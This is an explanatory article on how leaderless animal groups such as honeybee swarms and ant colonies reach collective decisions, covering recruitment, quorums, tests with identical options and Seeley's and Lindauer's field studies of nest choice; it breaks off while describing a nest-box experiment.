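# How groups without a leader reach informed collective decisions

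## Leaderless choice and the terms used to describe it

In leaderless collective decision-making, a group settles on one option although no member directs the others or knows all the options. Honeybee swarms and ant colonies choose their nests this way, and researchers study similar processes in robot swarms and groups of AI agents. The honeybee swarm is the classic case, partly because scouts advertise their finds on the surface of the swarm, where observers can film them. A swarm has to move into a single cavity, but a typical scout knows only one or a few of the candidates.

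### How bees and ants choose a nest

A honeybee colony that outgrows its hive divides in late spring or early summer. The queen leaves with about half of the workers, and the departing bees, up to 10,000 of them, cluster on a nearby branch. American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006) describes how they then choose a new home. Several hundred scouts search independently while the other bees stay quiet, probably to save energy. The scouts inspect the cavities they find. Honeybees prefer more than 20 litres of space and a small entrance several metres above the ground. Back at the cluster, a scout may perform a waggle dance, in which she repeatedly runs forward shaking her abdomen and circles back to her starting point. The length of the run indicates the site's distance, and its angle indicates the direction. Scouts dance more circuits for better sites. A scout is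 apt to dance 100 or more after her first visit to an excellent site, but only a dozen or so after visiting a mediocre one. Other scouts follow the dance, fly to the site and inspect it themselves, and dance for it only if they too find it good.

The number of scouts therefore grows fastest at the best site. Once enough scouts are there together, they return to the cluster and begin piping, a high-pitched signal that a bee makes by pressing her thorax against another bee and activating her wing muscles. Piping prompts the resting majority of bees to shiver until their flight muscles reach the 33 to 35 °C needed for flight. The scouts also run in zigzags through the cluster, buzzing their wings, which triggers take-off, according to *Initiation of Absconding-Swarm Emigration in the Social Wasp Polybia occidentalis*. They then guide the airborne swarm by streaking through it towards the new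 home.

*Group decision making in swarms of honey bees* (Seeley and Buhrman, 1999) showed how little each scout contributes. Seeley and Buhrman labelled every bee in three small swarms and filmed all the dances. Only 2 to 4% of the bees danced. The swarms considered between 5 and 13 sites each, but 76 to 86% of the dancers advertised just one. A bee may have seen a site without dancing for it, so the figures describe what scouts reported and are only indirect evidence of what they knew.

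Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* (*Leptothorax* in older papers) solve a similar problem in a different way. Their colonies live in fragile places such as hollow acorns, rotten twigs and rock crevices, and often have to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how a scout that judges a new site suitable leads a nestmate there, which is called a tandem run. The follower makes her own assessment of the site and may then lead others. Ants pause longer before recruiting to a poor site, so the population rises faster in a good one. When enough nestmates are inside, the recruiters stop leading and instead carry the remaining ants to the new nest. In *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration* (2002), carrying was three times as fast as tandem running, only a third of the workers ever recruited, and few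 ants had the opportunity to compare sites directly.

A bee swarm prepares together and leaves all at once, whereas an ant colony moves gradually, so some ants can begin to occupy one site while others are still recruiting to another.

### The basic terms

Both groups must agree on the best of n discrete options, which engineers call a best-of-n problem. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (Valentini, 2019) describes each option by its quality and its cost. For a swarm, a cavity's quality depends on its volume, height and exposure to the sun. Distance is a cost because scouts may never find a remote site, while a site too close to the old hive may bring swarms into conflict. If all options are equal in quality and cost, the group only has to pick one. This is called symmetry breaking, and an ant colony does it when it chooses between two identical nests.

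A consensus decision is a choice of one option that all, or nearly all, members then abide by, though usage varies. Valentini reserves the term for complete agreement and counts agreement by a large majority as a collective decision. Garnier and Moussaïd (2022), in *We the swarm*, require that all members abide by the choice, even if it does not satisfy them equally. The second definition fits house-hunting better because most bees and many ants never form an opinion of any site and go where the scouts take them.

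Recruitment is behaviour by which a member that supports an option brings others to support it. The waggle dance and the tandem run are both examples. Biologists often use the word for carrying too, but it is useful to keep the two apart because a carried ant arrives without having judged anything.

Recruitment produces positive feedback, a loop in which support for an option makes further support more likely: more scouts at a site means more dancers for it, and more dancers bring more scouts. Positive feedback alone would amplify a lucky early start as readily as a real difference in quality. What ties it to quality in bees is the strength of the dance. A scout visits her site repeatedly and shortens her dance by about 15 circuits at each return. American Scientist gives the arithmetic for two bees whose first dances have 90 and 30 circuits:

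90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits, against 30 + 15 = 45 circuits.

A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total advertising. With a steady decline of this kind, the total grows roughly as the square of the first dance's size, not counting dances by recruits.

The same decline leads to abandonment, in which a member stops supporting an option without any signal from others. In Seeley and Buhrman's swarms, 67 to 80% of the bees that first danced for a losing site had stopped dancing by the last hour before take-off, and the rest had switched to the winning site. Between 19 and 48% of those that first danced for the winning site had also stopped, which suggests that bees lose interest even in good sites. Seeley and Buhrman proposed that this loss of interest protects the swarm from deadlock, a stable split of support that prevents any option from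 winning.

A scout is uncommitted when she supports no site and is open to recruitment, either because she has given up her site or because her search turned up nothing. Swarms depend mostly on the unsuccessful searchers, because a bee that finishes dancing for one site stops dancing altogether about 80% of the time. The limited supply of uncommitted scouts creates negative feedback, a loop in which growth in an activity makes further growth less likely. As the leading site absorbs the available scouts, its own growth slows and its rivals run short of recruits. A rival's support shrinks once scouts abandon it faster than new ones are recruited.

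Competition for recruits can look like inhibition, and the 2006 account of the bees uses that word for the way a build-up at the best site reduces build-up at the others. More specifically, an inhibitory signal makes its receiver less likely to go on recruiting for or supporting an option. Honeybees use the stop signal, a brief vibration usually given while butting a dancing bee. When supporters of one site direct it at supporters of another, the effect is called cross-inhibition. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* reports that a bee that receives several stop signals becomes uncommitted again.

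Deliberation ends when an option reaches a quorum, the level of support that triggers action. At that point, scout bees start piping and ants start carrying their nestmates. A quorum differs from a consensus because it depends only on support for one option, so supporters of other options need not agree. For example, bee swarms on a nearly treeless island off Maine began to prepare for flight once 15 or more scouts were visible together at one nest box, even while other scouts were dancing strongly for a second box.

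### Decision variables, in brains and in groups

Neuroscientists use the term decision variable for a quantity that accumulates evidence about the options. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, distinguish it from the momentary evidence because it builds up from the first piece of information to the final choice. A decision rule, in the simplest case a threshold, determines the choice from the variable's level.

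In one example, a bag holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly to work out which it is. Each toss adds a weight to a running total. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of that result with the trick coin and its probability with the fair one, so heads adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 and tails adds log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. The total after n tosses, yₙ = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, is the decision variable. For a 5% risk of error in either direction, tossing stops with the answer "trick" at log 19, or about 2.94, and with the answer "fair" at −2.94. Seventeen heads in a row would be enough, but the trick coin raises the total by only about 0.02 per toss on average, so a typical test takes around 130 tosses. Setting the thresholds further from zero reduces errors but requires more tosses.

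Monkey brains contain something close to this running total. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* recorded from hundreds of neurons at once while monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity followed the noisy build-up of evidence during individual decisions.

Passino, Seeley and Visscher (2008), in *Swarm cognition in honey bees*, drew the comparison with swarms, pointing to parallel processing and spatially distributed memory in both. In a swarm, the number of scouts at a site corresponds to the running total. It rises with recruitment, falls with abandonment and triggers action when it reaches the quorum. Because each site has its own count, the process resembles what Gold and Shadlen call a race model, in which evidence for each alternative accumulates towards its own threshold and the first alternative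 to reach its threshold wins. The resemblance is imperfect because scouts at different sites draw on the same pool of recruits, so the counts don't grow independently as they would in a pure race.

A decision variable of this kind is emergent if many members produce it, it carries information about the options, it causes the outcome, and no member holds the whole of it. The number of scouts at a site meets the first condition because it results from many separate dances, visits and departures. It meets the second because scouts dance longer for better cavities, so the count rises faster there. Thousands of bees also produce the cluster's temperature, and take-off depends on it, but it reaches the same 33 to 35 °C whichever site has won, so it cannot determine the choice of site.

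The cause of take-off is harder to establish, because several things change together as a choice nears its end. In all three swarms they filmed, Seeley and Buhrman saw the dancers become unanimous before take-off, and they asked whether unanimity caused it or only accompanied something else, such as the gathering of many scouts at one site. Later experiments favoured the gathering, because take-off came later when researchers spread the scouts at one location across five adjacent boxes. Agreement among dancers still matters for the flight that follows, since swarms that took off with their scouts strongly divided could not fly away.

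The condition that no member holds the whole variable still allows a member to hold part of it. Scouts at a site must be able to sense roughly how many others are there, or a quorum could not trigger anything. Each scout therefore has access to the current number at one site, but she has no count for the rival sites and no record of the hundreds of assessments that produced the numbers. In an election, by contrast, the official who adds up the ballots holds the entire result.

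How much of a group's intelligence is emergent is debatable. Feinerman and Korman (2017), in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, place collective behaviour on a spectrum, from the amplification of what one insect knows to processes that exist only at the level of the group. They put house-hunting in between. They point out that the colony does not itself assess nest quality, although in principle it could, for example by moving into each nest in turn and using the density of ants to measure floor area. Instead, it combines sophisticated judgements that individual scouts have already made. On this reading, individual scouts evaluate the sites, and only the comparison between sites is emergent. This division seems right for bees as well.

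### What "without a leader" allows

Some members of a leaderless group can influence its decisions more than others. For *The influence of the few* (2018), Richardson, Mullon and colleagues fitted radio-frequency tags to the workers of six colonies of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* and made each colony choose between two identical nests five times. On average, only 29% of a colony took part in tandem runs, and 12% led any. Many of the same ants took part each time, and those that led many runs in one emigration tended to do so in later ones. Richardson and colleagues call this minority an oligarchy.

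The record of who led whom suggests that the ant "oligarchy" was not a group of leaders. The busiest ants had little to do with one another. Each gathered her own followers, and agreement on a nest extended only about two links from any given ant before falling to the level of chance. None could collect what the others knew, and followers still judged the site for themselves. Bees also differ in influence, if only because some happen to find better cavities. Seeley and Buhrman kept the queen bee in a small cage inside the cluster, and the scouts still reached agreement.

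A group is leaderless if no member collects all the information or gives orders, even if some members know more or start the process. Garnier and Moussaïd describe animals with private knowledge or pressing needs as apparent leaders because they are more likely to start a collective choice. In wild vulturine guineafowl, any adult can start a group movement and males have more influence than females, yet the group follows a majority rule when its members prefer different directions, according to *Compromise or choose*.

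The term "shared consensus" is stricter. Garnier and Moussaïd use it for a consensus that all or at least most members help to reach. A swarm in which 4% of the bees dance would not meet that condition by headcount. Leadership is also a matter of degree and can change with the task. Carlesso, Stewardson and colleagues (2024), in *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants*, treat following a few influential members and pooling everyone's opinion as two ends of a continuum. Longhorn crazy ants carrying a large prey item follow a few informed individuals, whereas weaver ants doing the same job pool the estimates of all the carriers. A bee swarm arguably moves along this continuum within an afternoon, because it chooses a site without a leader but depends on scouts that know the way to fly there.

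### Two research traditions

Garnier and Moussaïd trace two main traditions in research on collective choice. Voting theory took shape with the Marquis de Condorcet, whose 1785 essay related the accuracy of a majority to the size of the group. Condorcet also showed that voters who each rank the options consistently can together produce a circular ranking with no winner. The social choice theory that grew from his work has mostly treated forming opinions and pooling them as separate steps: people make up their minds, and a central procedure then combines their votes. Nearly 200 years after Condorcet's essay, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and other researchers of social insects studied groups that have no such procedure. They explained these groups' choices by self-organisation, in which members influence those they meet, opinions spread, and the option whose support spreads fastest is likely to win.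 Members of such groups form and pool their opinions in the same process. Unlike an election, an ant colony has no written rule for when a decision is over and which option has won, so researchers have to infer the rule from what the ants do.

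## When a group process counts as a decision

Researchers have no written rule to consult, so they also need some way to tell whether a colony or swarm has made a decision at all. Garnier and Moussaïd illustrate the difficulty with a water molecule that reaches a fork in a river. Nobody thinks the molecule chooses a branch, but that would be hard to prove by observing only its path. An observer could return the molecule upstream a few dozen times and count how often it takes each branch. If it takes the left branch more often, it may have chosen. A physicist would object that the left branch may be larger or better aligned with the current. If the observer then rebuilds the fork to be perfectly symmetrical, the molecule takes each branch equally often, which seems to prove that it never chose. A cognitive scientist would reply that even a molecule that could choose would have no reason to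 prefer either of two identical branches.

A bias can therefore come from the riverbed, and an even split can come from a lack of information, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a group made a decision. Garnier and Moussaïd conclude that what counts as a decision in a behavioural experiment is often arbitrary, because the process is usually hidden and always depends on outside conditions.

It can also be unclear who is taking part in a group decision. An election has a list of eligible voters and gives each vote a fixed weight. A fish in a school responds to only a few neighbours at any moment, and an ant on a scent trail may be following ants it never meets. Researchers often decide who counts as a member by convention, for example by including every fish in the tank.

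### The criteria in use

*Consensus decision making in animals* (Conradt and Roper, 2005) divides group decisions into two kinds. In a consensus decision, members choose between mutually exclusive actions with the aim of agreeing on one. In a combined decision, each member chooses for itself, possibly influenced by others, and these choices together affect the group. Coatis (relatives of the raccoon) that stay together while choosing between sites make a consensus decision. Starlings that keep joining and leaving flocks make combined decisions, even though they end up in clusters. Ants that take up foraging or nest cleaning according to local need also make combined decisions.

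The word "aim" is awkward here, since nothing suggests that a scout bee is trying to bring about agreement. Conradt, Roper and List (2010), in *Consensus Decisions*, gave a definition without it, in which members of a cohesive group collectively choose one action from a set of mutually exclusive options, and the choice binds them all in some way. Members comply because an animal that splits off loses the benefits of the group, at least for a while. This definition is easier to apply to insects because an observer can check whether a group stays together but not what its members intend.

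Conradt and colleagues also require an aggregation rule, a function that assigns a collective outcome to every combination of individual inputs. With three members and two options, A and B, there are eight combinations of votes. Majority voting assigns A to the four combinations that contain at least two votes for A. A dictatorial rule, f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁, also qualifies, because it assigns an outcome to every combination even though it ignores two members. Wild chacma baboons come close to a dictatorial rule when the dominant male picks a foraging patch against the interests of most of the troop. Group decisions in general therefore need an aggregation rule, and a leaderless decision needs one that does not let a single member determine the outcome.

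No bee applies such a rule to the whole swarm, but according to Conradt and colleagues, theoretical models suggest that one can arise from members' local behaviour. The formal definition still fits a swarm only loosely, because chance affects which scout finds which site and who follows whose dance. The same set of opinions could lead the swarm to different sites on different days, so the function would have to give a probability for each outcome under each combination of opinions.

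An aggregation rule may also produce a compromise that matches none of the options. Suppose 60 animals favour a shelter 10 metres to the left and 40 favour one 10 metres to the right. Their average preference is a point 2 metres to the left, where there is no shelter. Garnier and Moussaïd call this opinion averaging and reserve "collective decision-making" for processes that break the symmetry between options, so that the group ends up at one of them. Averaging can be a step in such a process. In their account of an election, collecting the ballots is a form of averaging, and the majority rule then turns the tally into a choice. The distinction is clear only when the options are discrete. If the animals could settle anywhere along a line, an average and a choice would look much the same.

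Whether a group averages or chooses can depend on its surroundings. Conradt and Roper describe a computer model of travelling animals in which each animal compromises between its own preferred direction and staying close to its neighbours. The group took the average of two preferred directions when they differed only slightly, and went the way the majority preferred when they differed widely. The animals followed the same rules in both cases, so a single trial of either kind would have misled an observer about what the group could do.

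Physicists often use a shorter definition. *Phase Transitions and Criticality in the Collective Behavior of Animals* (Romanczuk and Daniels, 2022) defines a collective decision as a majority committing to one option from an initially undecided state, and equates this with symmetry breaking. Requiring an undecided start usefully excludes groups whose members already agreed. Read literally, though, the definition does not require members to influence one another. If every animal prefers dark places and one shelter is darker, a majority will commit to that shelter from an undecided start even if no animal notices the others.

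Symmetry breaking alone does not distinguish animals from rivers either. Suppose the current at a fork scours the riverbed, so that the branch with slightly more water becomes deeper and draws still more. Even at a perfectly symmetrical fork, a chance difference could then send nearly all the water one way. This process has positive feedback and settles on one of two equal options, but calling it a decision would be odd because the outcome does not depend on any information about the branches. One mark of an emergent decision variable is therefore that it carries information about the options.

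### The identical-options test

In practice, biologists often begin by testing whether group members influence one another's choices at all. They offer the group two identical options and repeat the trial many times. If the animals choose independently, most trials should end in a roughly even split. If they attract one another, a small early difference should grow until most of them have chosen the same option.

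For 20 animals that each choose left or right with equal probability, the chance of a split of 16 to 4 or more extreme is

2 × (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 12,392 / 1,048,576 ≈ 1.2%.

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 16, 17, 18, 19 or all 20 animals can pick the left, and the factor of 2 includes the same splits in favour of the right. A split at least this uneven should occur about once in 85 trials. If we graph the number of animals on the left in each trial, independent choice gives a hump centred on 10, while strong mutual attraction gives a U shape, with most trials near 0 or 20.

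*Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* (Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié, 2012) collects U-shaped results from very different situations. Ants in a circular arena with two identical exits mostly escaped through the same one after researchers added a strong repellent. Disturbed honeybees mostly attacked one of two identical lures, because the stings they leave behind release an alarm scent that attracts more attackers. Young cockroaches gathered under one of two identical shelters. Each cockroach is less likely to leave a shelter when others are there, so cockroaches stay longer in the fuller one without needing a special signal.

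Repeating trials adds statistical confidence and also tests whether the options are equivalent. Both sides should win about equally often over many trials, and if the same side wins every time, the options probably differ in some way the researchers have missed. Even when both sides win equally often, a hidden influence that changes between trials, such as a draught from the left one day and from the right the next, could push most of the animals to one side in each trial and produce a U shape even if they ignore one another. Researchers can guard against this by controlling the surroundings and swapping the positions of the options.

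The test's result also depends on what researchers count. If voters chose independently between two equally good candidates, they would split almost evenly, and a graph of vote shares over many elections would have a hump in the middle. Yet each election would produce one winner whom everyone then accepts. Members' opinions can therefore form a hump even when the group makes a collective decision, if a separate rule converts the opinions into an outcome. The test is more informative for insect groups without such a rule, because only the members' influence on one another could lead them to the same option.

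### How independent choices can look collective

It may seem more natural to offer a group a good option and a bad one and see whether it picks the good one. Jeanson and colleagues used simulations to show why that is not enough. Their model, based on the cockroach experiments, has 26 animals and two shelters. In each second, an animal under shelter 1 leaves for the other with probability

Q₁ = σ / (k₁ + X₁^η),

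where X₁ is the number of animals under the shelter, k₁ is its attractiveness and η (eta) sets how strongly an animal responds to company. The constant σ scales the overall rate of leaving. With σ = 0.06, k₁ = 6 and η = 2, an animal that is alone leaves after about two minutes on average. If all 26 are under the same shelter, each stays for about three hours. With η = 0, the number of companions makes no difference.

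The model ran 1,000 times for each combination of settings, simulating 12 hours each time. When one shelter was ten times as attractive as the other, most animals ended up in the more attractive one whether η was 0, 1 or 2. Someone who saw only their final positions could easily conclude that the group had decided collectively in every case, although at η = 0 the animals were ignoring one another. Similarly, in the binomial example, if 20 animals each independently have an 80% chance of picking the better shelter, 16 or more will pick it in 63% of trials.

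When the shelters were identical, the cases could be told apart. The animals divided evenly on average at η = 0 and gathered strongly under one shelter at η = 2. Jeanson and colleagues therefore consider it essential to run a control trial with equal options before any trial with unequal ones. The same control would help show whether agreement among AI agents comes from discussion or from a bias they already share.

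At η = 1, the simulated animals responded to one another, but too weakly for the group to settle on one shelter. An even split is therefore poor evidence that members choose independently. Bifurcation analysis, a mathematical method that finds where a system's stable states change, can show how strong the response has to be. Group size also matters. Jeanson and colleagues report that groups of 50 cockroaches fed equally at two identical food sources, whereas most members of groups of 200 fed at the same one. Yet groups of only 20 could settle on a shelter, so a species may pass the test in one setting but not in another.

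### A recent test with hornets

Yellow-legged hornets, an Asian species that has invaded Europe and preys on honeybees, provide a recent example. Lacombrade, Doussot and colleagues had noticed that identical traps at the same place often caught very different numbers of hornets. In *Social attraction mediates collective foraging decisions in invasive yellow-legged hornets* (2026), they set two identical feeders of diluted honey 50 centimetres apart in an apiary in south-west France and photographed the hornets on them every 30 seconds, for 16 hours over four days. Dark tape hid the level of the food. The researchers swapped the feeders' positions every 15 minutes to reveal any preference for one feeder or one side.

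For each count, they tested whether the split differed significantly from 50:50. If hornets landed independently, about 5% of counts or fewer should pass such a test. The actual shares were much higher:

| Hornets on both feeders | Counts with a significant imbalance |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 93 of 256 (36%) |
| 50 to 99 | 29 of 129 (22%) |
| 100 to 149 | 52 of 77 (68%) |
| 150 to 199 | 7 of 8 (88%) |

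The hornets showed no lasting preference for either feeder. One feeder won 181 of 345 records (52%), and the winner changed often. Lacombrade and colleagues infer that the hornets responded to the sight or short-range smell of other hornets, not to long-lasting marks on the feeders.

They also treat the rise with group size as the mark of a collective decision. Part of that rise is probably statistical. With 20 hornets, a split has to reach 15 to 5 to be significant at the 5% level, whereas with 150 hornets 88 to 62 is enough. A mild attraction of constant strength would therefore produce significant splits more often in large groups. Photographs taken 30 seconds apart must also include many of the same hornets, so the counts are not independent trials. The image software miscounted by about seven hornets on average, which could create false imbalances in small groups and may help to explain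 why the share fell before it rose. Independent landing still can't easily explain the high rates, but the exact effect of group size is uncertain.

The team's trap experiments are more direct. Among pairs of identical traps, the catch was significantly uneven in 17 of 54 records with fewer than 100 hornets and in 40 of 72 records with 100 or more. The researchers then put 15 dead hornets in one trap of each pair and left the other empty. The trap with the dead hornets caught more in 42 of 51 records, or 82%. Because the researchers had created this difference themselves, some feature of the site cannot easily explain the result. Dead European hornets, a related species, also seemed to increase the catch, but there were only 12 such records. Lacombrade and colleagues caution that hornets may have entered the traps for a different reason, such as signs of prey, than the one that drew them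 to the feeders.

By the stricter definitions, the hornets' behaviour is closer to a combined decision than to a consensus decision, because they did not have to stay together and each could visit either feeder whatever the others did. The study shows that their choices depended on one another, but not that a cohesive group adopted one option that its members then had to follow.

### From collective choice to informed choice

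A test with equal options can show whether group members influence each other, but not whether that influence helps the group choose well, because no option is better than the others. The traps are an extreme example, because attraction to other hornets may often lead a hornet to food, but here it led to a container the hornet could not escape.

Forest tent caterpillars show that a group can stay together and still choose worse than its members do alone. Jeanson and colleagues describe experiments in which single caterpillars strongly preferred a nutritionally balanced food to an unbalanced one. Groups stayed together, as expected from the identical-options test, but they chose between the same foods at random and stayed with whichever they found first. Caterpillars lay silk as they walk and others follow it, which amplifies the first discovery before they can compare it with anything else.

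The next step is therefore to run trials with unequal options, which are most informative alongside trials with single animals. Suppose that an animal alone picks the better of two shelters 60% of the time. If 20 such animals ignored one another, an average of 12 would end up in the better shelter. If they all copied whichever animal moved first, nearly all would end up together, but in the better shelter in only 60% of trials. A group that combined its members' assessments should also end up together, and it should pick the better shelter in clearly more than 60% of trials. In a graph of the results, the U would be much higher at the end representing the better shelter.

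When options differ, a group may favour one because signals work better there, and not because the animals judge it to be better. Jeanson and colleagues describe black garden ants that had to cross a bridge with two branches, each covered with a different paper. The ants came to favour the branch where the scent trail was easier to detect, although individual ants behaved the same way on both. The order in which a group finds the options can also matter. When researchers gave Argentine ants a long path to food and later added a shorter one, most ants kept to the long path because their trail on it was already strong. A fair test of informed choice has to separate an option's quality from how well signals work there and whether the group found it first.

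### A hard case: ants that move their brood

Some colonies produce a well-coordinated result although their members seem to decide separately. Ants carry their brood (eggs, larvae and pupae) to the part of the nest with the best temperature and humidity. McGregor, Uslu and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation*, studied this in the Florida carpenter ant, *Camponotus floridanus*. They divided each of six colonies into two groups of 200 tagged workers with 50 larvae and 50 pupae. The nest floor had ten strips, nine at 23 °C and one at the preferred 27 °C. Twice a day, the researchers moved the warm spot to the opposite end of the nest and recorded which ants carried brood there.

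Only about 6% of the workers carried any brood in a typical session on the first day, and 7.4% of the workers made half of all the trips over the whole experiment. Of the ants that carried brood, 87% had visited the new warm strip first. The sooner an ant had visited the strip, the sooner she began to carry, but the time of her first contact with a nestmate that had been there did not predict when she began. McGregor and colleagues found no evidence that the ants shared information about the new location, and they note that an earlier study of the related *Camponotus fellah* also found no communication between carriers.

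Every day, they then removed all the carriers from one group of each pair and, as a control, an equal number of other workers from the second group. Transport slowed as the removals went on, and by the tenth day each of the six groups that had lost its carriers had at least one session in which no brood moved. Transport resumed in all six as soon as the researchers returned the removed ants, and 92% of the ants that carried brood that day had carried it before.

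On this evidence, moving the brood is a combined decision at most, even though it looks like a colony choosing a nursery. Each carpenter ant seems to have checked the temperature and acted on what she found. The carriers agreed because they shared a preference and faced the same conditions, like the simulated cockroaches with η = 0. In a bee swarm, by contrast, a scout's dance changes what other scouts do, and their visits and dances change the outcome in turn. The size of the active minority cannot distinguish the two cases, because in both a few insects act, the rest go along with them, and the group or its brood ends up in the better place.

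However, the analysis looked only for effects of contact between ants, so it could have missed carriers responding to brood that others had already put down. A nest with two equally warm strips would be a good test. Independent carriers should leave brood on both strips, while carriers that respond to existing piles should gather most of it on one.

### Whether a decision needs a group mind

Some philosophers would require more than any of these criteria do. They debate collective intentionality, where "intentionality" means the capacity of mental states to be about something. *Collective Intentionality in Non-Human Animals*, by the philosopher Robert Wilson, surveys the main positions. John Searle holds that all intentionality, collective or individual, exists inside individuals' heads. Michael Tomasello limits the collective kind to humans and their recent ancestors because it grows out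 of shared attention and relies on conventions and norms. Schweikard and Schmid define it as the power of minds to be jointly directed at things such as objects, goals or values. A swarm would probably fail all of these tests, since nothing suggests that bees have intentions such as "we will move to that tree".

Georg Theiner accepts that a hive may think but denies that this makes it a group mind, because he thinks a group mind must have at least two individual minds among its parts. If bees do not have minds, the hive is a single thinker made of mindless parts, as a brain is made of neurons. Wilson replies that individual bees plausibly have a limited, mostly perceptual form of intentionality. He adds that philosophers already take organism-like unity as a sign that a human group might have a mind, so such unity should not count against a hive. He sides with Bryce Huebner, who credits social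 insects with a minimal collective mentality that can include deciding and monitoring but not beliefs and desires.

Wilson is more cautious about human groups, where much of what looks like a group mind could be individuals thinking in ways that appear only in groups. He considers this explanation much less plausible for insects, because a colony does things that no single member does, such as matching its number of foragers to the richness of a distant nectar source. The argument seems weaker for nest choice, because a single ant that has visited two nests could in principle choose between them.

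A functional notion of decision does not require an answer to these questions. On this view, a group decides if it faces mutually exclusive options, information about the options influences a shared outcome through the members' interactions, and the group acts on that outcome. Researchers can test for each condition without knowing what, if anything, it is like to be a bee. Wilson argues that insects show either that animals can act collectively without any collective intentionality, or that there is a form of it that does not need "we-intentions". The functional notion is compatible with both possibilities.

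One objection is that this definition is too broad, since a network of simple sensors that vote on whether to open a valve would also qualify. That seems acceptable as long as "decision" means only what the definition says. Saying that a swarm decided on a hollow tree then describes how its members' information produced the move. It does not imply that the swarm wanted the tree, believed it was the best or could be held responsible for a mistake.

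The table applies the criteria to four cases. The river's current does not reshape the fork. The independent animals all prefer the darker of two shelters and ignore one another.

| Criterion | River at a fork | Election | Independent animals with a shared bias | Bee swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive options | No, water can take both branches | Yes, for a single post | For each animal, but not for the group | Yes, the swarm needs one cavity |
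| Aggregation rule | No, there are no opinions to combine | Yes, a written one | No, only an observer adds up the choices | Yes, through recruitment and a quorum |
| Majority commitment from an undecided start | No | Yes | Yes, if the bias is strong | Yes, counting bees that follow the scouts |
| Settles on one of two equal options | No, the water divides | Yes, even by one vote | No, the animals split about evenly | Yes |
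| Information about the options affects the outcome | No | Yes, through the voters | Yes, but each animal uses only its own | Yes, through the scouts' inspections and dances |
| Result binds the group | No | Yes | No | Yes, the swarm moves together |
| Consensus decision | No | Yes | No | Yes |

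## Field records of honeybee swarms choosing a nest

Much of the evidence that a bee swarm meets these criteria comes from people who sat beside swarms and noted or filmed what the scouts did. The choice of nest has serious consequences for the bees. In temperate regions, as Seeley (1982) explains, a colony stores 10 kilograms or more of honey as fuel to keep its cluster warm through the winter, so the cavity has to be snug and large enough for the stores.

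### Lindauer's swarms

The German zoologist Martin Lindauer published the first detailed account of swarms choosing a nest in 1955. He was working in Munich with Karl von Frisch, who had recently decoded the waggle dance that bees use to report food. According to American Scientist, Lindauer noticed bees dancing on a swarm that had settled outside the university's zoological institute. They carried no nectar or pollen, so he suspected that they were reporting nest sites. He watched several swarms for days, noting the location each new dancer indicated and marking her with paint to avoid recording her twice. When he managed to run beneath a swarm as it flew, it always ended at a cavity in the place the last dances had indicated.

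In 17 of the 19 swarms he studied, the dances narrowed to a single site before take-off. The other two took off while their dancers were still divided. In one of these, the Balkon ("balcony") swarm, one group danced for a site 600 metres to the north-west and another for a site 800 metres to the south-west, and the airborne bees seemed to be pulled both ways. *Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003) adds that this swarm lost its queen in the air and failed completely, while the other divided swarm settled again, reached agreement and moved.

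Lindauer also gave a swarm two hives of equal size, one of them sheltered by brush. Between 20 and 30 scouts visited the sheltered hive, and their dances were lively. Only three visited the exposed hive, and they danced sluggishly. When he moved the shelter to the other hive, the few bees there began lively dances and the bees from the first hive stopped. The dances therefore depended on the shelter, not on the hive's location or which bees had found it. According to Seeley (1977), Lindauer's other criteria for a good site included dryness.

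A major limit of his method was that he recorded only each scout's first dance, so he could not tell how long she went on advertising a site. He saw some bees give up one site and later dance for another, and suggested that dancers reach agreement by influencing one another, but he could not measure how much this switching contributed to agreement.

### Filming every dance

Video allowed Seeley and Buhrman to make a complete record of the three labelled swarms already described. They filmed 12 to 16 hours of dancing per swarm, spread over three days, then spent more than 250 hours analysing each set of tapes.

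| Swarm | Bees | Bees that danced | Sites advertised | Sites reported in the first half of the process | Chosen site's place in order of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,252 | 73 | 13 | 11 | 9th |
| 2 | 2,357 | 47 | 5 | 3 | 2nd |
| 3 | 3,649 | 149 | 11 | 11 | 7th |

The three swarms were artificial, and the second contained bees left over from the first, so they are not fully independent. The proportion of dancers may also be low, since it averaged 6.3% in five natural swarms that another researcher studied.

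The sites were on average about two kilometres away. Most attracted only one to three dancers and disappeared from the dances within a few hours. In the first two swarms, only the site eventually chosen ever had more than ten dancers in a two-hour period. In the third swarm, site A took a strong early lead and then faded. By the first evening, site B was ahead of site G, with 13 dancers to 9 and 920 waggle runs to 765. The next morning G gained while B weakened, until rain stopped the dancing. On the third day every dancer advertised G, and the swarm left just before noon.

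Most supporters of losing sites had stopped dancing by the end, and death does not explain this, because only 3 of the 47 dancers in the second swarm were missing. A minority of bees switch sites, but swarms do not seem to need them. In *Collective decisions and cognition in bees*, Visscher and Camazine (1999) removed bees that had switched sites, and the remaining bees took no longer to choose. This suggests that a swarm can compare sites without needing scouts that have seen several of them.

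### How a dance encodes quality

Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, measured how scouts' dances vary with the quality of a site. To control what the scouts found, they took swarms to Appledore, a nearly treeless island off Maine with few natural cavities. They offered each of two swarms a 40-litre and a 15-litre nest box and filmed the dances, then swapped the volumes and filmed again to separate the effect of box size from that of location.

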